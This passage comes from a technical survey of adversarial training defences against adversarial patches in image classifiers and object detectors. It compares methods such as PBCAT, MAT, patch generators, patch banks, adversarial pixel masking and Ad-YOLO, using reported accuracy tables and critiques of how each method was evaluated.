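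Updating both networks once takes four forward and backward passes through the classifier, one for the generator and one for each of the three parts of the classifier's loss. This is little more computation than training on the three kinds of images would take without any attack. Training took two to three hours in total on a single GTX 1080 Ti, an ordinary graphics card of its time. Gittings and colleagues write that the first phase lasts 500 epochs, but 500 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take far longer than three hours, so their "epoch" must be much shorter than a full pass.

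The finished classifiers resisted patches made against the original networks better than patches made against the defended ones. With patches made against the original network, VGG-19 classified 64.2% of the images correctly when the patches covered 10% of the image and 49.5% when they covered 25%. With patches made against the defended network, it classified 41.0% and 14.7% correctly. Increasing the number of target classes from 1 to 50 did not noticeably change accuracy, so a single generator can apparently cover quite a few classes.

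The same gap was far wider on detectors. In *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse trained a patch generator for all 80 COCO classes. Its patches make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as a person where the patch is. The generator's loss is the detector's own loss, computed as if the correct answer were a box of the target class around the patch. The detector then trains on clean and patched images with the true boxes.

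The table gives mAP in percent for ten classes, under patches covering 5% to 25% of the image. "Old patches" were made by attacking the undefended detector, and "new patches" by attacking the defended one. The last column shows the effect of random noise in a square of the same size.

| Detector and backbone | Undefended, old patches | Defended, old patches | Defended, new patches | Defended, noise |
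|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 36.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.5 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 38.9 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 30.9 | 4.4 | 33.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 28.3 | 7.9 | 37.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.4 | 40.6 | 14.9 | 40.4 |

Under the old patches, most of the defended detectors did almost as well as under plain noise. New patches brought four of the five back below 10%. Patches with a smoother, more natural texture were a problem even when they came from the undefended network, with Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 reaching only 9.7% under them.

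Gittings and colleagues think the generator probably did not produce enough different attacks, perhaps because of too little training, the wrong optimizer or a poor schedule. Resolution may also have contributed, because the generator made patches of 64×64 pixels, while the test attacks optimized patches of 300×300, with about 22 times as many pixels. The detectors had therefore never trained on patches with such fine detail, although they resisted the old patches, which also had finer detail than the training patches.

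The detector version also took a lot of compute. The paper reports training the generator alone for 270,000 epochs and both networks together for another 270,000. These "epochs" must be batches rather than passes through COCO, which has 118,287 training images. Even so, 270,000 batches is a common length for a long standard training run on COCO, so the defence added the equivalent of at least two such runs to the original training.

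The main danger of this approach is mistaking a failing generator for a successful defence, because in both cases the generator's patches stop fooling the network and the training curves look good. A developer can only tell the two apart by freezing the trained network and attacking it from scratch. Training with Li and Ji's generator needs the same check.

### Using each backward pass twice

A single backward pass can provide gradients for both the image and the weights, because the gradient passes back through all the layers before it reaches the image. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the image gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient during the weight update, and discards the other each time.

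"Free" adversarial training, a method from 2019 for invisible perturbations, uses both gradients at once. Li and colleagues apply it to patches in PBCAT. For each batch of images, the program repeats these steps eight times:

1. Add the current patches and the faint whole-image noise to the images, then run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the detector's weights with one part of the result.
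3. Update all the patches and the noise with the other part, and clip them to their allowed ranges.
4. Use the same gradients to choose which parts of each patch to keep for the next round.

Repeating each batch eight times would make training eight times as long, so the method goes through the dataset only an eighth as often, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. PBCAT trains for 48 epochs. If that figure includes the repeats, as the published algorithm suggests, training goes through COCO only six times, using each image eight times in a row.

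For Faster R-CNN, a patch may change each colour value by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the range. Each step of the attack changes the value by 8/255, so eight steps are just enough to reach the limit from no change. If the patch could take any colour, as a printed one can, covering the full range in eight steps would require much coarser steps of about 32/255. The smaller limit on colour changes helps make such a short attack possible. The published algorithm also doesn't reset the patches between batches, so the attack on each new batch starts from the pattern left by the last one.

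PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN on eight RTX 3090 cards, compared with 34 hours on the same cards for $L_\infty$ training, which uses the same shortcut. It took 38 hours for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR. Across the three detectors, PBCAT took between 29% and 50% longer than $L_\infty$ training. Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase to choosing the patch areas, which their program does on the CPU, and expect it to shrink if that work moves to the GPU. If they are right, the patches themselves add very little time to $L_\infty$ training.

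They describe the computation as comparable to that of standard training, which follows from the number of passes, but they give no training hours for a detector without adversarial training. The hours they do report also exclude the adversarial pre-training of the backbone, which for a YOLO detector could take more time than reusing gradients saves.

With this shortcut, the patches are always slightly out of date, because the program computes each patch step against the old weights and then applies the patch to a network whose weights have just changed. The weights also change eight times on the same few images, which could make training less stable. Li and colleagues did not train a version of PBCAT with a full PGD attack, so it is unknown how much robustness the shortcut loses. PBCAT still provides useful robustness with the shortcut, since Faster R-CNN reached an AP50 of 77.6 under a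 white-box universal patch, compared with 56.1 for $L_\infty$ training.

UAT also takes one patch step per batch, and it failed badly on Tiny ImageNet. PBCAT may avoid that problem because it attacks many objects with separate patches, rather than training on a single pattern that the network can memorize. MAT's results support this explanation. With 1,000 stored patches and one gradient step, MAT still reached 45% accuracy under the worst attack, compared with 9% for UAT.

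### Making a bank of patches in advance

The developer can also make all the patches before the final training begins and paste them in like any other image augmentation, so no attack has to run during that training. Ji and colleagues prepared a set of patches this way for Ad-YOLO, a version of YOLOv2 that also detects patches as objects.

To get varied patches, they alternated between attacking and retraining. They trained an ordinary YOLOv2 and attacked it, retrained the detector on pictures with the resulting patches, attacked the new detector, and continued until they had four detectors. They attacked each one from five starting points, for 20 runs. From each run they saved ten patches at equal intervals, 200 in total. They used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing.

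Each attack run took one V100 card one day. Training a detector took four cards four days, or 16 GPU-days, and they trained five detectors, including the final Ad-YOLO. The total is

$$20\times 1+5\times 16=100\ \text{GPU-days}$$

An ordinary YOLOv2 would have taken 16 of these, so the defence added 84, mostly for retraining detectors rather than making patches. Each later detector could be trained only after patches had been made against the one before it, so on the eight cards available, five four-day trainings and four one-day rounds of attacks add up to at least 24 days.

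For comparison, training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight GPUs, or about 15 GPU-days. The GPUs, datasets and detectors all differ, so the ratio between the two figures means little. But a method that avoids running attacks in the final training clearly still takes a lot of compute if the developer has to train several detectors to fill the bank.

Reusing a bank of patches for several detectors reduces the compute needed per detector to make the patches. The 20 attack runs and three intermediate retrainings took 68 GPU-days, which would be 6.8 GPU-days each if spread over ten detectors. This works only if the patches are effective against all ten. Thys and colleagues found that a patch made for YOLOv2 transfers poorly to Faster R-CNN, so one bank may not work for two quite different architectures.

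Skipping the intermediate detectors would save 48 GPU-days but would also remove much of the variety. Ji and colleagues saw large differences between patches made for different detectors and fairly small ones between patches made for the same detector. This similarity within each detector also weakens the test with the 40 reserved patches, because they came from the same four detectors as the training patches. On the same unseen photographs, Ad-YOLO's AP for people was only slightly lower with the reserved patches (77.8%) than with the training patches (78.7%).

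The larger risk is that the attacker makes a patch unlike any in the bank. Results on such patches conflict. Ji and colleagues report an AP of 80.3% for Ad-YOLO and 33.9% for YOLOv2 against a new patch optimized for the finished detector. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the method on Faster R-CNN and attacked it adaptively, its AP50 was 39.0, hardly more than the undefended detector's 37.3. New patches also defeated the detector that Lee and colleagues trained on ready-made ones. The likely reason, given by Metzen and colleagues, is that a network can easily overfit to patches that stay fixed or rarely change.

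### Choosing among the methods

Running a full attack on each image is still practical when training a small classifier to withstand image-specific patches. The CIFAR10 results support using random positions and at least 50 colour steps. There is no comparable evidence that the other methods work against these patches.

If the likely threat is a printed patch that has to work in many scenes, MAT is the strongest candidate. Its evaluation covers several kinds of attack and repeated training runs, and it takes hardly more computation than a weak attack from scratch. A developer should start the collection of patches from photographs and cut gradient steps before cutting the variety of patches.

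PBCAT's gradient reuse suits detectors with many objects per image and a ResNet-50 backbone, because the computation doesn't grow with the number of patches. MAT is easier to adopt for a detector without a robust backbone, since Metzen and colleagues trained their YOLOv3 from scratch. However, they tested patches beside the objects, so someone who wants to protect people holding patches would have to repeat the test with patches on the people.

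A generator is attractive for an existing classifier because a few hours of extra training on one GPU gave a real improvement. The detector results are a strong reason not to assume that detectors would benefit in the same way. Banks are best used as a supplement, for instance as starting patches for a MAT collection, which would then keep changing with the network. None of these papers tests that combination, but it would address the main weakness of a bank and reuse patches the developer has already made.

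## Adversarial training for object detectors

A classifier makes one prediction per image, so the inner attack raises a single loss, usually with one patch. Because a detector makes many predictions per image, the designer of its adversarial training must choose which kind of error the patches should cause, which objects should carry them, and where on each object to place them.

### Several kinds of error

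A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong label, draw its box in the wrong place or report an object that isn't there. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, describe the usual training loss as having three parts:

$$L_d = L_{cls}+L_{loc}+L_{obj}$$

$L_{cls}$ measures errors in the labels, $L_{loc}$ errors in the box coordinates, and $L_{obj}$ errors in the objectness score. An attack can raise the total loss or only one of these terms, and the resulting patches differ. Suppose one change to a patch would shift a person's box and raise $L_{loc}$ by 2, while another would lower the person's objectness score and raise $L_{obj}$ by 1.5. An attack on the total loss would make the first change, even though the detector would still report the person and someone trying to stay hidden would want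 the second. Adversarial training that uses only attacks on the total loss may therefore include few patches that hide people.

*LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training methods for object detectors usually depend on a single attack objective, perturbation limit and detection loss, and that they may therefore work less well against other attacks.

The choice of objects to patch during training matters too. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, compares two adversarially trained baselines, one trained with patches on stop signs and the other with patches on people. The baseline trained with patches on people did noticeably worse when the attacked objects were stop signs. In that test, both baselines also faced a type of pattern they had not trained on.

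### How a patch can give away the box

Unlike a classifier, a detector has to predict each object's position as a bounding box. If every training patch is at the same place in its object's box, the detector can use the patch to locate the box.

Suppose the patches are always centred on the object, and their sides are 80% of the shorter side of its bounding box. If a person's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the patch is 80×80 pixels. A detector that finds the patch can infer the box's centre and width, and only has to estimate its height. This is much easier than recognizing a person behind a distracting pattern.

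Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, used this placement when they adversarially trained YOLOv3 on the Inria pedestrian photographs. They then tested it with squares of random noise placed on the people. The noise lowered the undefended detector's mAP from 87.4% to 84.9%, as expected when the squares cover part of each person, but raised the adversarially trained detector's mAP from 88.9% to 95.4%. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained detector used the squares to find the people.

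Their experiment on COCO supports this explanation. They trained with one patch per image, at a random position unrelated to the objects, and noise lowered the trained detector's mAP from 51.6% to 49.4%.

Leakage can make a weak defence look excellent. In another run on Inria, a detector trained with 50-step attacks scored 82.3% on clean images and 97.4% under a new 50-step attack, but only 56.8% under a 300-step attack. Testing only with the training attack would have hidden this weakness. A higher score under attack than on clean images is a good reason to look for leakage.

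Li and colleagues place PBCAT's training patches at random within each box so that they don't reveal its exact centre. Bayer and colleagues also use random positions when they train YOLOv10 to find people. Randomly placed patches can still contain some information about the box. PBCAT draws positions from a normal distribution around the centre, so the patch is most often near the middle. It also makes the patch's side a fixed share of the box's diagonal, which the detector could learn to use.

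A patch anywhere in an object's box also reveals that an object is present. Bayer and colleagues put patches on only a quarter of the people in training because, at a higher rate, the detector might treat the patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there. PBCAT puts patches on half of the objects. This teaches the detector that an object may appear without a patch, but every patch it sees is still on an object.

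Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* that when an adversarial texture repeatedly appears on people during training, the detector begins to treat the texture itself as evidence of a person. Their method, InsCAT, makes the detector's features for a person with the texture resemble those for the same person without it, and separates both from the features for the texture alone. With InsCAT, the rate of false detections on textures without a person was 7.3%, compared with 46.9% for a baseline called AT-Mix.

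A simpler precaution would be to paste some patches onto the background during training, with no box around them. Tests, at least, should include such patches. Bayer and colleagues do this by placing patches at random in the image. Li and colleagues put patches only on objects in their tests, so the tests can't show whether PBCAT makes a detector report people where there is only a patch.

### How PBCAT makes a training image

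PBCAT combines small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. Apart from the reuse of gradients that keeps the computation low, the steps are as follows:

1. Give each object a patch with a probability of one half.
2. Choose the centre of the patch at random, as described above. Set its side to $s=\lambda\sqrt{w^2+h^2}$, where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the object's box. For Faster R-CNN, $\lambda$ is $\sqrt2/5$, or about 0.28.
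3. Divide the patch into an 8×8 grid of 64 sub-patches, and compute the average size of the loss gradient in each.
4. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages and restore the original image in the others.
5. Add noise of at most 4/255 to every value in the image, also chosen to raise the loss.
6. Train the detector on the result with the true boxes and labels.

A 100×200 box has a diagonal of about 224 pixels, so the patch is about 63 pixels on each side. If it lies fully inside the box, it covers 4,000 of the box's 20,000 pixels, or 20%. Each sub-patch is about 8 pixels wide. After step 4, the strong part of the perturbation covers 10% of the box, usually in several separate pieces.

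The share before selection is $0.08\,(w/h+h/w)$, which is 16% for a square box and more for long, thin ones. If a box is more than about 3.4 times as tall as it is wide, the patch is wider than the object.

Like the shortlist Wu and colleagues used for classifiers, this selection uses large gradients to identify vulnerable locations, but it needs no extra runs of the network to test them.

### Weak training patches and strong test patches

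PBCAT's training patches are visible, but their colours are limited. For Faster R-CNN, they can raise or lower each pixel value by at most 64 on the 0–255 scale. On a dark coat with a value of 20, a training patch can reach at most 84, or 88 with the noise, whereas a printed patch can be white.

The detector can therefore partly see the coat through the training patch, whereas a real patch hides what is behind it. Training patches also have less contrast than those an attacker can print. Even if the inner attack always found the most harmful patch within the limit, this would guarantee nothing about patches outside it.

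The tests show that the protection carries over considerably to the patch used against people, which has no such limit. This may be because training on smaller changes forces the attacker to use stronger ones. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared patches with ordinary pieces of photographs. Patches made against an ordinary Faster R-CNN had about the same amount of coarse contrast as the photographs at the largest scale measured. Patches made against a detector with $L_\infty$ training had more contrast than the photographs at every scale. A stronger pattern uses more of the range an attacker can print, and may leave less room to do further harm.

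Li and colleagues don't compare 64/255 with other limits, so it is unclear whether it is the best choice. They used a limit of 32/255 and smaller patches for FCOS and DN-DETR. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, a patch in the 100×200 box has a side of 45 pixels and covers 10% of the box, or 5% after selection. These two detectors were less robust than Faster R-CNN. The weaker training patches could be part of the reason, but the detectors differ too much to tell.

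### How well PBCAT resists patches

The table gives AP50 in percent under white-box attacks. In the test on people, one universal patch is meant to hide everyone in the Inria photographs. In the test on COCO, every object gets its own patch, optimized for 200 steps.

| Detector | People, undefended | People, $L_\infty$ | People, PBCAT | COCO, undefended | COCO, $L_\infty$ | COCO, PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
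| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 | 18.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |

On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT more than halved the accuracy loss under attack that remained after $L_\infty$ training. On clean photographs of people, the PBCAT-trained detector had an AP50 of 95.4, slightly below the undefended detector's 96.2. DN-DETR improved even more under attack, from near-total failure to an AP50 of 56.3.

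On FCOS, PBCAT is only 4.1 points better than no defence against this patch. Li and colleagues point out that it beats $L_\infty$ training by 28.1 points, but most of that gap arises because $L_\infty$ training made FCOS much worse than it was with no defence.

The COCO results also look different from those on people. PBCAT's advantage over $L_\infty$ training was 7.1 points on Faster R-CNN, but only 1.1 on FCOS and 0.7 on DN-DETR. $L_\infty$ training alone could have provided nearly all of the protection on FCOS and DN-DETR against patches optimized for each object. The patches in PBCAT's training seem to help much more against a universal patch. Rao and colleagues found on CIFAR10 that universal patches were easier to resist, and the same may be true here.

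It is also hard to judge how much PBCAT lowers a general-purpose detector's clean accuracy. Li and colleagues say the drop is slight, but they report clean scores only for people. With $L_\infty$ training, accuracy on people hardly changed while AP50 over all COCO classes fell by about 13 points. A developer who needs all 80 classes should measure clean accuracy on all of them before choosing PBCAT.

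Patches made for other models did less harm. PBCAT raised AP50 from 31.7 to 90.9 against one set of patches optimized on an undefended Faster R-CNN, and from 54.4 to 86.3 against another. This is a weak test because the attacker had no access to the defended detector. When Li and colleagues made patches against one PBCAT-trained detector and used them on another, AP50 was between 59.9 and 83.1.

### Choosing which parts of the patch to keep

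Several versions of PBCAT on Faster R-CNN show how much the choice of sub-patches affects robustness. All of them include the faint noise. The scores are AP50 in percent under the universal patch on people.

| Part of the training patch kept | AP50 |
|---|---|
| Whole square, no division | 72.8 |
| Random half of 64 sub-patches | 59.0 |
| Best 30% of 64 sub-patches | 51.3 |
| Best 50% of 64 sub-patches | 77.6 |
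| Best 70% of 64 sub-patches | 63.0 |
| Best 50% of 16 sub-patches | 78.3 |
| Best 50% of single pixels | 67.4 |

Choosing sub-patches by their gradients worked much better than choosing them at random. The gain over a whole square was only 4.8 points, although the selected sub-patches cover half the area. Dividing the patch into 16 sub-patches worked as well as 64 in this test. Li and colleagues chose 64 because it did better against adversarial textures.

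As the share of the square that is kept grows from 30% to 50%, the score rises to 77.6, but it falls to 63.0 at 70% and rises again to 72.8 for the whole square. It is hard to see why keeping 70% should be worse than keeping half or everything. If the scores vary by ten points or more between training runs or attacks, the 4.8-point gain from keeping half the square instead of all of it could be chance. Repeating a few of these runs with different random seeds would settle this. Until then, the division into sub-patches is the least certain part of the method for someone worried only about patches.

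### Why square patches alone failed

Training on PBCAT's plain square patches, with neither the noise nor the selection, gave no protection, with an AP50 of 35.4 compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. On classifiers, however, Wu et al. and Rao et al. each got good results from patch training alone.

Other researchers have trained detectors on patches alone with some success, so detectors as such are probably not the reason. Chiang and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on COCO this way, using patches at random positions and ten attack steps per training image. Under a 30-step white-box attack, the trained detector reached an mAP of 41.9%, compared with 26.1% for the undefended one. Metzen and colleagues also got good results against universal patches by training on a stored collection of patches and no faint noise.

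The classifier experiments and these two detector experiments used stronger patches than PBCAT. The classifier patches could take any colour and were updated over several attack steps, whereas PBCAT's patches have a limited colour range and change by only one step per weight update. A detector could learn to resist PBCAT's patches and still fail against a printed one.

Weak patches can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same patches added about 17 points with the noise and nothing without it.

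The pre-trained backbone may explain the difference. PBCAT starts from a backbone that already resists faint noise, and Li, Chen and Hu found that later training can destroy this resistance. Training only on patches leaves most of each image clean, so it does little to preserve the resistance. Faint noise over the whole image would preserve it, and the detector could then build on it to resist patches. Li and colleagues instead say that the noise keeps the detector from overfitting to patches and covers places where an attacker might put one. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

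The ablation therefore shows that patches this weak are not enough on their own in this training procedure, which doesn't contradict the classifier results. A direct test would be to train Faster R-CNN on patches alone, but allow them any colour and optimize each for 25 steps or more. If that also failed, there would be a real difference between classifiers and detectors to explain. Until then, there is good reason to keep the noise in PBCAT, since it made a larger difference against patches than any other part of the method.

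### Masking the patch in front of a frozen detector

Chiang and colleagues wanted to protect detectors that other people had already trained, and they expected adversarial training to work badly for this. A patched image produces very different features inside the network from a clean one, so weights that suit one may not suit the other. A well-trained detector's weights are fitted to clean images, and changing them to handle patches may make the detector less accurate on clean images.

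Their method, adversarial pixel masking (APM), leaves the detector as it is and puts a second network, MaskNet, in front of it. MaskNet takes an image and gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the image by these numbers, so 1 keeps a pixel and 0 turns it black. With $g$ for MaskNet, $\xi$ for its weights, $f$ for the detector and $\theta$ for the detector's weights, the objective is

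$$\min_\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p}\;L\big(f(x'\odot g(x';\xi);\theta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $x'$ is the image $x$ with the patch $p$ on it. The inner attack uses the gradients of both networks, so it looks for patches that MaskNet fails to cover as well as patches that fool the detector. The training then changes only MaskNet. Since the loss also rises if MaskNet hides useful parts of the picture, it has a reason to leave clean pixels alone.

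Like PatchCleanser's masks, this mask removes the patch's misleading information but leaves part of the image missing. On COCO images, patches moved the detector's features an average distance of 1.381 from those of the clean image. Masking reduced that distance to 0.286.

The table compares APM with adversarial training of the detector itself, both with YOLOv3. The figures are mAP in percent under white-box attacks.

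| Test | Undefended | Adversarial training | APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 52.3 | 51.6 | 52.0 |
| COCO, 10 attack steps | 34.7 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| COCO, 30 attack steps | 26.1 | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| Inria, clean | 87.4 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| Inria, 30 attack steps | 0.5 | 77.8 | 89.4 |
| Inria, 100 attack steps | 0.0 | 48.6 | 88.3 |

The COCO comparison is the fairer of the two. APM was more robust, and its lead grew from 2 points at 10 steps to 4.9 at 30. It was also faster in use, taking 204 milliseconds per image compared with 3,021 for the adversarially trained detector. That detector produced so many overlapping boxes that processing them took more than two seconds per image, so the training had evidently harmed it in ways that mAP doesn't measure.

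On Inria, both methods had patches at a fixed place on every person. Chiang and colleagues did not freeze the detector's weights, because the dataset is small and the patched images served as extra training data. APM's mAP rose from 87.8% on clean images to 92.2% with noise patches, which suggests that it used the patches as a clue to the boxes. Chiang and colleagues argue that it can't, because a masked patch is black and doesn't activate the detector's neurons, but a black square always in the middle of a person is just as regular a clue as a patch.

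When they did freeze the detector on Inria, APM scored 83.0% mAP on clean images, 84.7% with noise and 82.0% under the 30-step attack. These figures show strong protection and almost no sign of leakage, but clean mAP was 4.4 points below that of the undefended detector. At least on this dataset, APM still has the trade-off that Chiang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Some of APM's mistakes come from its masks. MaskNet sometimes leaves part of a patch visible, or covers so much of the image that the detector misses people near its edge. Some masks also made the detector report people who weren't there.

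Masking can also be combined with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues blur suspicious regions before the image reaches a Faster R-CNN already trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. They find these regions with a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly brightness changes between neighbouring areas at several scales. The mask needs no training, but the detector has to run four times on each image.

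Three adaptive attacks used the person-hiding patch. One followed the gradients through the whole system, one also penalized strong contrasts that would trigger the blurring, and one kept the patch within a narrow range of greys and muted colours. In the worst case, AP50 was 58.8 with blurring alone and 88.0 with blurring and $L_\infty$ training together. The same detector without blurring scored 55.5. The combination beat PBCAT's 77.6 on the same kind of test, and it would be interesting to try the blurring with a PBCAT-trained detector.

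Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that strong patches trigger the blurring, while patches weak enough to avoid it change the image so little that the trained detector can resist them. Their proof supports only part of this explanation. It shows that a small change to the pixels has small wavelet coefficients, but the reverse need not hold. A patch of one flat colour has coefficients of zero everywhere inside it, even if it turns a black coat white. A smooth patch could therefore avoid the blurring and still change the image a great deal. The second attack, which pushes towards such patches, was the most effective against the combination but still left AP50 at 88.0.

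### Mixing attacks with different aims

Training a detector against only one kind of failure may leave it vulnerable to other kinds. Winter and colleagues tested this with attacks that spread changes over the digital image. They found that training on a mix of strong attacks made detectors more robust than training on any single attack. In the best mix, some attacks targeted the predicted locations of objects and others targeted their predicted classes.

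Their benchmark leaves out patches, so it is only indirect evidence here. A whole-image attack can change every object's features a little, while a patch changes one region a lot, so a mixture that helps against whole-image attacks may not help against patches. The choice of loss also made little difference in the $L_\infty$ training of Li, Chen and Hu, but they used one loss at a time, so their results don't show what a mixture would do.

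For patches, a similar mixture could include some that hide objects, some that change labels and some that create false detections. One reason to try this is that patches with different aims have exposed different weaknesses. The patches of Metzen and colleagues did most of their harm by causing false detections of traffic lights, while those in the PBCAT tests hide people. Using only one kind of patch per image would avoid extra passes, but each kind would then appear less often.

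Winter and colleagues also propose two measures that help distinguish the failures. The first, $AP_{loc}$, is average precision with all classes treated as one, so a wrong label doesn't count as an error. The second, the classification success ratio, is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Suppose an image contains four people, and the detector labels two correctly, calls one a dog and misses the fourth. The classification success ratio is 2/4, while $AP_{loc}$ counts three people as found. A patch that hides people lowers both measures, while one that only changes labels lowers just the classification success ratio. Reporting both would show which kind of error remains after patch training.

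### YOLO and transformer detectors

Transformer detectors have been tested less with patch training than older designs, and the PBCAT result on DN-DETR is the clearest evidence available. Without a defence, DN-DETR was the most vulnerable of the three detectors to the patch on people. This is consistent with Winter and colleagues' finding that recent whole-image attacks made on other models transfer badly to transformer detectors such as DINO, because the attacker here had DN-DETR's own weights.

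Bayer and colleagues ran the largest recent study of training YOLO detectors on patches, using YOLOv10. They made patches against the ordinary detector, trained a new detector on images with those patches, attacked that detector, and repeated the process until they had five hardened detectors. Each round added one patch in one version of the experiment and three in another. They also compared training on only the latest patches with training on all patches made so far.

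Clean AP stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 throughout, but robustness improved only partly. When each round of training used one new patch and no earlier ones, every hardened detector did better than the ordinary one against the first patches, but patches from later rounds did much more harm on average. Averaged over all pairs of patches and detectors, the patches lowered AP by 0.10 more than plain grey squares did.

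With three patches per round, the detectors became better at resisting the patches they had just trained on but worse at resisting those from the round before, apparently because they had forgotten part of what they had learned. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to protect the detector.

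Their conclusion applies most directly to this form of training, in which the patches stay fixed while the detector trains for 100 epochs. The detector had at most a few dozen patches to learn, and the program resized them but did not rotate them or change their colours. In their classifier tests, Metzen and colleagues used a collection of 1,000 patches that kept changing. A YOLOv10 trained on patches that change as it trains might do considerably better.

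PBCAT would be one way to train a YOLO detector against patches if a robust YOLO backbone were available. When Zhang and colleagues tried $L_\infty$ training on YOLOv8, the original backbone forced a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, so they replaced it with a ResNet-50. The modified YOLOv8 still had an AP50 of only 66.3 on clean Inria photographs, compared with 96.0 for Faster R-CNN with the same kind of training, and its AP50 fell to 38.3 with the patch on people. Someone who already uses a YOLO detector may therefore find it more practical to keep its weights and train a mask in front of it, as APM does, than to retrain it with PBCAT, though the evidence for APM comes from the much older YOLOv3.

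## Adding a patch class to an object detector

Patch training teaches a detector to find people who carry patches, but the operator still can't tell from the output that someone tried to hide. A developer can address this by adding "patch" to the classes of objects the detector already labels. Ji and colleagues did this with Ad-YOLO, which draws one box around the person and another around the patch.

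### How Ad-YOLO works

The training patches come from Inria-Patch, the bank of 200 patches that Ji and colleagues made by attacking an ordinary YOLOv2 and three retrained versions of it. They reserved 40 patches for testing and used the other 160 as follows:

1. Paste the patches onto people in the Inria training photographs.
2. Keep each person's box and label, and add a box labelled "patch".
3. Train a YOLOv2 with one extra class on these images, together with clean photographs from Inria and Pascal VOC.

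Only the last layer of the network changes. Each candidate box has five numbers for position, size and objectness, plus one score per class. With a 13×13 grid, five boxes per cell and the 20 Pascal VOC classes, that makes

$$13\times13\times5\times(5+20)=21{,}125$$

numbers per image. The patch class raises the total to $13\times13\times5\times(5+21)=21{,}970$. The additional 845 numbers are one patch score for each box, so the output grows by 4% and the running time hardly changes.

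The person and the patch usually get separate boxes. The centre of a patch on someone's chest often falls in the same grid cell as the centre of the person, but YOLOv2 predicts five boxes of different shapes for each cell, so a tall box can fit the person and a squarer one can fit the patch. Ji and colleagues chose this design because YOLOv2 was good at detecting overlapping objects from two classes.

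Ad-YOLO finds people behind patches because its training images showed such people with their boxes still marked, as in any other patch training. It doesn't remove the patch from the image or use the patch label to compute the person's score. In some crowded pictures, it missed a patch and still found all the people.

The extra label might still help indirectly. To detect patches, the detector must learn features, in the layers that all classes share, that distinguish an adversarial pattern from clothes and bodies. It could then use the same features to discount the pattern when scoring the person class. Testing this would require training the same detector on the same patched images without the patch label, which Ji and colleagues did not do.

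### The reported results

Adding the class reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. The mAP over the 20 Pascal VOC classes fell from 73.05% to 72.35%, and AP for people on clean Inria test photographs fell from 88.13% to 86.91%. On the same photographs with the reserved patches, AP was 77.82% for people and 83.91% for patches.

Against new white-box patches, Ad-YOLO's AP for people was 80.31%. The ordinary YOLOv2 scored 33.93%, and the three retrained detectors scored 58.62%, 56.38% and 61.65%.

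The paper presents the gap between 61.65% and 80.31% as an advantage over adversarial training. However, Ad-YOLO had different training patches as well as an extra label. It trained on patches made against all four detectors, while each retrained detector could train only on patches from earlier rounds. Some of Ad-YOLO's lead may therefore come from more varied training patches, which also helped the YOLOv10 detectors of Bayer and colleagues.

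### Reasons to doubt the white-box result

The new patch did less harm than the ready-made ones, leaving AP at 80.31% rather than 77.82%. It should have done more, because an attacker who has Ad-YOLO's weights can try all 40 reserved patches and use the most harmful one. The strongest possible attack is therefore at least as harmful as that patch, which alone would probably reduce AP below 77.82%, since that figure is for a mixture of patches.

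The two tests may have differed in how they sized or placed the patches, which could explain a 2.5-point gap. But an attack that follows the detector's own gradients should clearly beat patches made for other detectors. When it doesn't, it most likely failed to find a good patch.

The attack's loss may have caused this failure. Ji and colleagues reused the attack of Thys and colleagues, which lowers the highest objectness score in the image. In an ordinary detector of people, that score usually belongs to a person, but in Ad-YOLO the patch is an object too. Suppose the patch's box has an objectness of 0.9 and the person's box 0.7. The gradient then comes only from the patch's box, so the attack changes the pattern to hide the patch. It starts to lower the person's score only when the patch's score has fallen below 0.7, which may never happen if Ad-YOLO recognizes patches well. The three retrained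 detectors had no patch class to divert the attack, so the comparison with them may favour Ad-YOLO.

A better test would directly minimize the person score, which is the product of objectness and the probability of the class "person". Thys and colleagues found this loss less effective than objectness alone against an ordinary YOLOv2, so a tester should try both losses on Ad-YOLO and report the lower AP.

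Li and colleagues got a much worse result when they rebuilt Ad-YOLO on Faster R-CNN. Their version had an AP50 of 39.0 under a white-box patch, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. Under the two adversarial textures, its AP50 was 0.5 and 0.2.

Li and colleagues reimplemented Ad-YOLO from its published description because no code had been released, and they changed the detector so that all the defences in their comparison shared one architecture. Their result shows that the recipe does not automatically protect another detector. It doesn't show how the original Ad-YOLO would perform under the same attack, because nobody tested the original weights against it.

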